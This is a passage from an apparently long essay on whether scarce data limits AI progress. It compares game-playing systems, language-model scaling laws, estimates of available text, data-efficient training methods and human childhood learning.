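Another experiment with rule 54 reproduces the contrast between minimax and AlphaZero on a small scale. Models that had to predict the row 64 updates later directly needed longer and longer descriptions as their computing power grew, probably because they were learning more of the shapes that drift across the row and collide. Models that wrote out sixteen intermediate rows did worse until their computing power passed a threshold. Then they suddenly did better with a much shorter description, most likely by applying the rule step by step. On this view, AlphaZero's millions of weights make up for the computing power that minimax would need, which nobody has.

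The theory is less complete than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove large increases only for output that merely looks random, like that of the generators used in encryption, which holds almost nothing to learn. Assuming a standard conjecture in cryptography, they prove only that learnable structure can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They explain AlphaZero by analogy and did not measure it.

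Researchers trained models on the same online collection of ordinary chess games, written out in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final board. The other gave the board first, so a model had to work out how the game might have got there. The second version was harder to predict, and models learned more structure from it. After fine-tuning on 50,000 further examples, the two kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the board-first version were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

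The data-processing inequality still applies to anything the rules leave open. By playing itself, AlphaZero could learn that a sacrifice wins, but not which sacrifices a particular opponent tends to overlook. Perfect play in chess depends only on the rules, so a program can learn it without examples from the world. The lower limit from the counting argument therefore doesn't apply to perfect play, and neither does the scarcity argument's claim that the world holds too few examples. The only difficulty is computing the best moves, and computing power limits the number of practice games.

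### AlphaStar and the human head start

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up economies and armies in real time, proved harder to learn from scratch. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating people, training on 971,000 human games (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). At about ten minutes each, those games add up to about 18 years of play. The Register (2019) reported that imitation alone put AlphaStar in the top 16% of human players.

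AlphaStar improved further through self-play. No single strategy in StarCraft beats all the others, so a program that plays only its latest self may forget how to beat an older one. DeepMind therefore ran a league in which many versions played one another, starting with versions that had all trained on human games (DeepMind, 2019). Halfway through training, AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.5% of players. By the end, it ranked in the top 0.15%, with a Grandmaster rating for each of the game's three races.

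Accounts of how long AlphaStar practised differ, with some giving 13,300 years and others 60,000. Vinyals and colleagues don't state a total in years, but their figures support the lower number. Twelve learning programs ran for 44 days, each processing about 50,000 steps a second. Every step was used twice, so each program processed about 25,000 new steps a second. A step covers about 0.37 seconds of the game on average, so the total is roughly 13,300 years. Counting the repeated steps as new would double it to about 27,000, still less than half of 60,000. Part of the confusion may come from an earlier version of AlphaStar, whose league ran for 14 days and gave each agent up to 200 years of play, according to bit-tech.

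The human games were a tiny share of the total, about one year of play in every 700, but they gave AlphaStar a starting point. Two players acting at random in StarCraft rarely do anything resembling a plan, so they learn little from the results of their games. Patel pointed out that language models face the same difficulty. StarCraft's publisher happened to have nearly a million recorded games to share, and few other activities leave a comparable record.

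AlphaStar also stopped learning once its training ended. Some leading players suspected that its win rate levelled off because each region has only about 200 Grandmasters, who met it often enough to work out its habits. Their explanation is anecdotal, but we would expect this result when people who can learn from a handful of games play a program that no longer learns.

### Practice inside a learned model

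AlphaZero had the rules, and AlphaStar could run as many copies of StarCraft as it needed. Other systems get only a little real play, use it to learn how the game behaves, and then practise in their own predictions. EfficientZero (2021) and its successor, EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024), do this for Atari video games. They learn to predict how each action will change the situation and the score, then search through these predictions much as AlphaZero searched through real chess positions. They also return to old recordings as their models improve and draw better lessons from them.

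A standard test of such systems allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human tester. EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 across 26 games, but a few very high scores raised that average, and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the games. It scored about 62,000 points in *Asterix*, where the human scored 8,500, but only 100 in *Private Eye*, where the human scored 70,000.

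Most of the games it lost have rare rewards or large mazes. If the system never reaches a reward in two hours of play, it has no evidence that the reward exists. People have some idea where to look because they already expect keys to open doors. Imagined practice can work out the consequences of what the system has seen, but because of the data-processing inequality, new facts about the game have to come from real play. An earlier system called Agent57, which was allowed much more real play, beat the human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set.

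The Dreamer systems apply the same idea to Minecraft, a game of exploring and building. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first system to collect diamonds in the game without human demonstrations. Doing so takes thousands of decisions, with very little reward along the way. Its 2025 successor, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the game. It learned a model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings by paid players, practised entirely inside that model, and then collected diamonds in the real game. It clearly outperformed earlier imitation systems that had used a hundred times as much data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap also found that only 100 of the hours needed a record of the players' keystrokes and mouse movements, and the rest could be plain video, which is far easier to find.

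Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that a fair comparison between people and machines should count imagined practice. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the other 39,999,900 internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million total important. A person playing chess in his head takes in little else at the time, so imagined games use up part of a lifetime's experience rather than adding to it.

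One reply is that people may also run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. If so, they have had far more practice than their hours of real play. Byrnes finds that implausible, and neither side offered a measurement. He grants that imagined practice is useful to anyone with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data. That concession matters more to the scarcity argument than his objection does, because the argument is about how much data the world can supply. EfficientZero V2 shows that two hours of real play can be enough where tens of millions of games once seemed necessary, at least in games that give frequent rewards, but it doesn't show that machines learn as people do.

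### Why games are easy to supply with data

Chess can be simulated exactly, so whatever AlphaZero discovered in practice was also true of the real game. A learned model only approximates its game, and an extensive search for high scores may find the model's mistakes instead of good moves. Simulators of physical tasks have the same weakness. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, the player has to discover the rules before practice can begin.

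Trials also take little time. AlphaZero averaged about 1,400 games a second when training on chess. At one game an hour, the same training would have taken 5,000 years.

The third advantage is a clear score. A program can recognise checkmate instantly, without a human judge. If a person spent one minute deciding who won each of the 44 million games, the judging would take 84 years without a break.

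Two-player games have a further advantage. When a system plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate it does, so the difficulty is always about right and even a beginner wins some of the time. Single-player games lack this advantage. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a novice can play for a long time without scoring, systems that learned only from the score made almost no progress. Researchers got better results by adding a second reward for reaching situations the system had not seen before.

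## Language: the largest store of examples

Human writing is the largest store of examples any network has learned from, since each token in a text is an example of what follows the tokens before it. A computer can always generate more chess games, but the supply of human writing is limited. How much more models can improve by learning from it depends on how much they gain from additional text and how much text is left.

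### What more text buys

Researchers score a language model by its loss. At every point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 is what someone would score after narrowing every token down to about seven equally likely choices. The scaling law that Patel relied on predicts the loss of a model that reads its training text once:

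L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A/N^α is the size term and B/D^β is the data term, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights and 500 billion tokens of training text. Developers at the time mostly enlarged their networks and kept the amount of text about the same. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers make the best use of computing power if they double the tokens whenever they double the weights. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla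 did better on a wide range of tests than Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same computing power but with four times the weights and about a quarter of the text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the advice on balancing weights and tokens.

The fitted constants held up less well. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of dots off a published graph, and found that the 2022 constants did not fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Their constants also implied that Chinchilla should have been trained on about 70 tokens per weight, but they had used 20, which is close to what the re-fitted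 constants imply.

| Constants | α | β | Tokens needed to halve the data term | Data saved by a network of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 12 times as many | 4.4-fold |
| 2022, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 11 times as many | 5.2-fold |
| 2024 re-fit | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 6.7 times as many | 7.4-fold |

Halving the data term of the loss takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens, where β is the data exponent. With the re-fitted constants, the data term makes up 0.075 of Chinchilla's total loss of 1.97. Halving it would take 9.3 trillion tokens, halving it again would take 62 trillion, and a third halving would take about 410 trillion. All three together would lower the total loss by about 3%.

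### A network of unlimited size

The last column of the table shows how much text a developer could save by building a bigger network, a question Patel raised. If N grows without limit while the loss stays at Chinchilla's level, the size term disappears and the data term can grow to equal the two old terms combined. With the re-fitted constants, the old size and data terms are 0.081 and 0.075, which add up to 0.157 before rounding. Solving 2085/D^0.3658 = 0.157 gives about 190 billion tokens, a 7.4-fold saving. With the printed 2022 constants, the terms are 0.083 and 0.163, and the answer is 320 billion tokens, a 4.4-fold saving.

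*The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the saving at a factor of about 10 for a model whose developer balanced size and training text to minimize compute. The formula for this case, (1 + β/α)^(1/β), gives 8.5 with the 2022 constants and 7.1 with the re-fit. Patel's figure is therefore a little high, which strengthens his point that bigger networks alone can't close the gap with people.

None of these numbers is precise, because an infinitely large network is as far as one can get from the models used in the fit. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the standard formula errs by several percent when size and text are badly out of balance. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

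L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The new exponent k cancels out of the calculation above because it applies to the loss both before and after the network grows. But adding k changes the best-fitting values of the other constants, and the saving depends on those values.

A more basic objection is that loss is a poor measure of skill. It averages over every token, and most tokens in a web page are easy or unimportant, so a model could get much better at algebra while its loss hardly changed. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models beat people at guessing the next token, though nobody would say that those models understood language better. A sevenfold saving in text prediction therefore doesn't imply the same saving on a skill such as bookkeeping.

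### How much text there is

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to estimate when the text would run out. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected the size of future training sets in two ways, from past growth and from the amount of text that would suit the computing power they expected companies to have. To estimate the stock of high-quality text, they added up digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. These sources made up roughly a third to a half of existing high-quality collections, so the researchers scaled up the total and arrived at about 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest training set at the time had 2 trillion. On both projections, demand would catch up with this stock before 2026.

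Their estimate for text of any quality was much less certain. Five methods, from counting web pages to imagining a recording of all human speech, together gave a range of 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion words. The researchers expected this larger stock to last until sometime between 2030 and 2050. A summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), used a poll of Epoch's own staff to estimate only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of AI models by 2040.

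Demand caught up with the stock of high-quality text roughly when predicted. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of its size. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, which is above the central estimate of the stock. But developers did not run out of text, because they had learned to pick usable pages out of the ordinary web. Villalobos and colleagues had listed this among the reasons their forecast might be wrong.

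Epoch's 2024 revision started from the amount of text on the indexed web, removed the share too poor to train on, and then raised the total because models can usefully train on the same text several times. It estimated about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and Epoch expected training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. Some later papers mention only 2026. *A Stargate for Data*, an essay on the market for training data, also puts useful public text at about 300 trillion tokens but doesn't explain how it got that number.

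Recent training sets are smaller than that, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, some of them machine-written, and Patel puts leading models in 2026 at tens to hundreds of trillions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows 3% a year while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times the computing power calls for twice the tokens. A company that started with 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and doubled that every year would reach 288 trillion in 2028.

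That would end one easy way of improving models, but the scaling law suggests that more text would improve them only slightly. Increasing the training data from 62 trillion tokens to 410 trillion, more than Epoch's whole estimated stock, would lower the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model by about 0.01. The shortage is more serious in some areas. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English among those where text is already scarce.

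### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to stretch a fixed amount of text is to train on it more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, a result that *q0* (2026) and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) both take as their starting point. After that the gains shrink, and eventually the model gets worse at predicting new text because it has begun to memorise the old. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a term for this to the formula. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of passes, then

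L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ

The third term counts a token read for the fifth time as if it were new, and the last term adds a penalty for the repetition. The penalty is zero for a single pass. Because the fitted δ and κ are both greater than 1, it grows more than proportionally with the number of extra passes and with the size of the network relative to its text. A large network has more room to memorise, so under ordinary training the thought experiment with an infinitely large network would fail as soon as any text was repeated.

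Kim and colleagues saw this happen when they trained networks with as much computing power as they needed but only 200 million tokens of web text, which is Patel's estimate of how much language a person takes in by adulthood. With standard settings, a network of 1.4 billion weights did worse than one of 600 million. They fixed this with weight decay, a form of regularisation, which is the general name for methods that discourage memorising. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount of weight decay. Bigger networks then did better than smaller ones again, and the 1.4-billion-weight model matched what the standard method would have achieved with 2.1 times as much text.

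Ensembles saved more text. An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights, train separately on the same text, and average their predictions. Each network learns somewhat different patterns and makes different mistakes, so the average is better than any single network's prediction. Five networks of 1.4 billion weights each were equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Kim and colleagues extended the trend to infinitely many networks of infinite size and estimated a limit of 5.2 times. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, but a single small network kept 83% of the benefit when they trained it on a mixture of the original text and text that eight networks had generated.

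Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, worked out how to choose these settings in advance. Earlier recipes kept weight decay fixed, so past a modest budget, more computing power made the predicted loss worse. Baron and colleagues found that the best weight decay rises by nearly 60% each time the number of passes doubles and by about a third each time the network doubles in size. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe's lowest loss was 3.35. Theirs reached 3.27 with the same computing power and just under 3.20 with ten times as much. Reducing the loss from 3.35 to just under 3.20 is equivalent to choosing among about 24.5 equally likely tokens instead of about 28.

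The largest claimed saving in data comes from Q Labs, a company where several of Baron's co-authors work. Its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold saving isn't directly comparable with the figure of 3.75, because each depends on how good the ordinary model used for comparison was.

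All of these models are tiny by current standards. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on elementary science and common-sense questions, and the best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9%. The savings held steady up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most used in their experiments, but a leading model trains on more than ten thousand times as much. If a fivefold saving did carry over to that scale, and companies kept doubling their training sets every year, they would run out of text a little over two years later than they otherwise would.

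The results for a single subject are more encouraging. Kim and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion weights and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies, trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a model trained on the full 73 billion. The comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used its original settings. On the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and repeated passes alone had raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. Still, this kind of result would matter far more to a company with a modest collection of legal or medical text than the loss on web pages.

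### Filtering and rewriting

Filtering improves a collection of text but makes it smaller. In 2024 the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a set of web pages containing 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu, the 1.3 trillion tokens left after a classifier kept only the most educational pages. A model learns more from each token of FineWeb-Edu, but the set has less than a tenth as many. Developers who filter strictly will therefore run short of text sooner unless they also repeat or rewrite it.

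In rewriting, a language model turns an existing page into another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested this on 200 million tokens of web text, against a baseline that already had well-chosen weight decay and repetition. An outside model rewrote each page up to 32 times. Training a new model on the mixture improved its predictions of ordinary web pages as much as 1.48 times the real text would have, though the gain had nearly levelled off by the 32nd version. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the figure to 1.64. Splitting up the original page and inserting machine-written explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

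These gains may come partly from the outside model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was trained on far more text and could have added facts missing from the 200 million tokens. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) largely ruled this out in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They pretrained a model on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite them, and trained a second model of the same size on the originals and the rewrites together. At every size they tried, up to 3 billion weights, the second model beat the best result obtainable from the originals alone.

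Like AlphaZero's practice games, these rewrites make existing information easier for a network to learn but add no new information about the world. The method therefore has to include real text. A model that trains only on the output of earlier models can deteriorate, a problem called model collapse.

Roberts and colleagues also ran the experiment with an outside rewriter, SmolLM2, whose imported knowledge clearly affected the results. The best share of rewritten text was 32% for predicting general web pages at their largest budget, and 100% for mathematics and code. SmolLM2 had been trained on better collections of mathematics and code than the web pages contained, so its rewrites were better training material than the originals. Training on rewrites alone cut the error on mathematics from 1.33 bits per byte to 0.80. The trained models could also outperform SmolLM2. The model trained on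 the 32% mixture used about a tenth of SmolLM2's computing power and predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better. It was furthest behind on programming languages, which its web pages hardly covered.

### Facts that few people wrote down

A large collection can still contain too few examples of a particular thing. Every English sentence shows something about English grammar, but a minor composer's date of birth may appear on only one page. A model can't work out the date from patterns in other people's birthdays, so it can only memorise it. Memorising takes repetition, as the experiments with made-up biographies showed.

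Kandpal and colleagues measured the effect on real text in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, got about a quarter of the questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than half when there were around ten thousand. Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose so slowly with size that Kandpal and colleagues thought size alone would never be a practical remedy. Letting the model look up a relevant document helped much more.

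Today's models know far more than BLOOM did, and many can search the web, so it rarely matters if a model does not know someone's birthday. People look up such facts too, and forgetting them does not make anyone less intelligent. Rare facts are a clear case of scarcity, but they are weak evidence that scarcity will block general intelligence. Supporting that conclusion requires a case where the model lacks a skill.

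### A language from one book

A language with almost no written text is a better test, because using it is a skill with rules of its own. More than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive used in most training sets, are in English, while most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages barely appear there. Kalamang, spoken on an island off western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers, but the linguist Eline Visser wrote a detailed grammar of it. In 2023, she, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues used the grammar in an experiment described in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*.

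Researchers gave language models parts of a Kalamang grammar, a word list and about 400 sentences with translations to read before answering, without changing the models' weights. All the material comes to about 250,000 tokens, 1/400 the size of the smallest training set in the experiments above. The models then translated new sentences, and a program scored the results from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters they shared with a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0.

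Models that can process more text at once have narrowed the gap. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given all the materials at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Meta reported in 2025 that Llama 4 Maverick, given the full book, scored 46.7 into English and 50.8 into Kalamang. Its score into Kalamang was higher with half the book, at 54.0. Visser's grammar is free online, so newer models may also have been trained on it.

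In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues had already found a likely reason why using less of the book works better. They separated the book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that nearly all the benefit came from the sentences. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on those sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book. The models hardly used the stated rules and learned instead from a remarkably small number of examples.

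The models could manage with so little Kalamang text because they had already trained on trillions of tokens in other languages, from which they had learned how verbs and possessives work and what people tend to talk about. The Kalamang results are therefore good evidence for transfer, but provide little evidence about how much text a learner needs for its first language. The human translator had the same advantage, having already learned at least one language.

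## A human childhood: learning from little data

Unlike the person who learned Kalamang from a book, a child learning to talk doesn't already speak another language, and has little material to learn from. Recordings of young children suggest that adults say a few million words a year around them, which would come to tens of millions by age 12. Researchers who compare children with language models usually round this up to 100 million. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates an upper limit of 105 million words for a four-year-old, assuming 100 words a minute, 12 hours a day, every day. The author, who has a four-year-old, thinks the true number is 10 to 100 times lower.

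Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 27 trillion words. That is 270,000 times the 12-year-old's 100 million. The ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the models also learned much that a child doesn't, including dozens of languages, tax law and organic chemistry. A fairer test is to train a network on about as many words as a child hears and then check what it has learned.

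### Networks that read as much as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. The organisers offer a collection with 29 million words of speech to children, plus children's stories, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles. Under the 2025 rules, a model could process up to a billion words in total, enough for ten passes through the collection.

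The models learn grammar well. One test shows them pairs of nearly identical sentences, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether they give the correct one a higher probability. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen et al., 2025) reports that some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Wilcox et al. (2025) had concluded from the first round that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way a child plausibly does. A learner therefore doesn't need trillions of words, or a human brain, to pick up most of English grammar.

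The entries did worse on tests of understanding. They scored below both Llama and people on questions about the meaning of short passages, even after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of a task. They scored under 60% on a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gives 50%. They were also much worse than children at noticing when an answer breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for instance by being irrelevant.

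The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning with plain-text questions, but they gave up the idea because models trained on so little text can't reliably learn from what is in their prompts. Earlier research found that the internal mechanism for this kind of learning forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 to 40 childhoods' worth of words.

Progress has been slow. In the 100-million-word category, no 2025 entry beat the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained for comparison. Entrants most often presented the text in a child-like order, from easy to hard, but the best results came from changes to the network or the training objective. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced the 2026 round, which keeps the same word limit.

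### What a genome can hold

Children may need fewer examples because they inherit part of what they would otherwise have to learn. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to 775 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes allows a byte for each pair.) A model with five trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much. *AI Learning Efficiency* argues from a similar calculation that the genome can't contain anything like a pretrained language model. The essay adds that any inherited knowledge of language would have to suit every language, since genes don't vary with the language people speak.

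The genome is also far too short to list the brain's connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated that identifying one of 100 billion nerve cells takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds. Evolution can therefore pass on rules for growing a brain but not a complete list of its connections, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

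Such rules can be short and still specify a very large network. For example, "connect each cell to its nearest neighbours" works for any number of cells. Zador and his colleagues similarly trained a small artificial network to produce the weights of a large one, given only a short label for each of the two units that a weight connects. This compressed several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and without further training, the rebuilt networks could perform nearly as well as the fully trained originals.

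Comparing the genome with a model's weights is misleading, because children also learn from experience. At Ord's estimate of three bits per token, the 100 million words a child hears in 12 years contain about 400 million bits, or 50 megabytes. The genome is 15 times that size. Even if only a tenth of it concerned the brain, a child would inherit more information than it hears in those years.

The Occam bound gives some idea of how much inherited information could help a learner. If the learner may be wrong on 1% of cases, each bit by which a prior shortens the right rule reduces the number of examples guaranteed to be enough by about 69. One megabyte of well-chosen assumptions would reduce it by about 550 million. This shows only that the genome has room for a powerful prior. Much of the genome is repetitive or has no known function, and nobody can yet identify a megabyte of it that encodes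 such assumptions.

Some of what a child inherits may be drives. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that the genome specifies what a child finds rewarding, such as novelty or other people's approval, and that these rewards steer the child towards useful experience. A drive could take few bits to encode and still affect years of learning. Byrnes doubts that such rewards explain most of the difference between people and machines.

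### What the senses add

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data a child receives through the eyes by multiplying two million optic nerve fibres, carrying ten bytes a second each, by 16,000 waking hours. By that calculation, a four-year-old has received about 1.15 million gigabytes, 57 times as much as a language model trained on ten trillion tokens of two bytes each.

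LeCun's rate is probably too high. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or about ten bits per fibre instead of LeCun's 80. If the second eye adds only 20%, because its view mostly overlaps with the first's, a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is still 15 times the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits in a training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits per token.

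Most of those bits repeat what the child has just seen. For this reason, the essayist Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw rate meaningless, giving the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a screen. He puts the content of an image at a few hundred or a thousand tokens. If a child saw a completely new scene worth 1,000 tokens every second, the total by age 12 would be 200 billion tokens, less than 1% of Qwen3's training text. Real scenes change much less often.

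Blind people provide stronger evidence against the idea that humans learn efficiently because they receive so much sensory data. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months and went on to earn a university degree. She could still touch things and move about, so her case doesn't show that a mind can develop from words alone.

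Sights could still help by showing what words refer to. Researchers have tested this with SAYCam, recordings from cameras that three children wore on their heads. According to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025), the families filmed for about two hours a week, and one child's recordings run from 6 to 30 months of age. In 2024 Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of that child's video (*EgoBabyVLM*, 2026). The network learned to produce similar outputs for a video frame and the words someone spoke at that moment, and different outputs for mismatched frames and words. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), it learned which words went with which objects and could apply those words to new objects.

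Sixty-one hours is less than 1% of the time the child spent awake over those two years. A small sample of a childhood therefore contains enough to learn the names of some common objects without built-in knowledge of language. The child helped choose the data, though, because the camera pointed wherever the child's head turned.

Larger studies have followed. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data from all three SAYCam children. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Its models again learned the names of objects, but they did far better when their visual part was first trained on images from the internet. Learning to see from a child's own video seems to be harder than matching words to things.

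Children may inherit a better start in vision or learn more from each hour, or the models may simply have had too little video. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day has 3,650 hours of experience by its first birthday, one and a half times the total recorded from all 48 children.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that networks are trained so differently from children that such models provide no evidence about how children learn. His objection may be a good reason for psychologists to be cautious, but it matters less here because the scarcity argument is about whether the data contain enough information to learn from.

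### Games with the familiar cues removed

By adulthood, people can also draw on everything they learned as children. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They told players only to finish quickly using the arrow keys. Then they changed how things looked or worked without changing the shortest route to the goal, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

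| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
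| Plain blocks sit among many identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for saved players some time, but less than the more general assumptions that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things which look alike behave alike. When all the visual cues were missing, players wandered almost at random and many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. Some said they could finish only by memorising the route.

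To check that the altered games weren't just harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning system on a smaller game, because the full game was too difficult. Hiding what objects were, where they were or what they were for made no significant difference to the system. Making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its network had a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking patches alike.

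In a simple game of this kind, people needed about 3,000 actions and the system about four million. If removing every cue slowed people elevenfold there too, they would need 33,000 actions, still less than a hundredth of the system's total. Familiar cues therefore account for much of the human advantage but not all of it. Part of the rest must come from assumptions the players still had, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning the game on its side or reversing the controls, which broke these assumptions, raised the time to about three minutes.

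We can't tell from the experiment how much of this knowledge the players inherited, though they must have learned some of it, such as that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues note that babies treat objects as connected wholes by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The most useful assumptions in the game are thus the ones that appear earliest, perhaps because they are innate or easy to learn.

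Assumptions can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Better ways of learning

Children may also learn more from each experience because they choose it. Someone can find a number between 1 and 1,024 with ten yes-or-no questions if each question halves the range. If they instead ask each time whether the number is above a randomly chosen cutoff, they usually need more than a thousand questions. A child who asks about whatever puzzles them most could in principle reduce the number of questions they need by a similar amount.

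Gwern doubts that children seek out informative experience. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and as a boy he spent weeks running Mario into the first pit because he liked the sound it made. His examples show that children are far from ideal investigators, but even a slight preference for informative experience might help. In 2025, BabyLM added a category in which a larger model responds to the learner's writing, but so far this works less well than ordinary training on text.

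The brain's size is another possible advantage. Under the standard scaling law, making a network infinitely large would reduce the text it needs only about sevenfold, but Gwern thinks that very large networks could need far less if engineers trained them differently. He labels his proposal speculative and rates his confidence in it as "unlikely". It starts from an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long after that, the network sometimes starts getting the new ones right, because it has found a general method.

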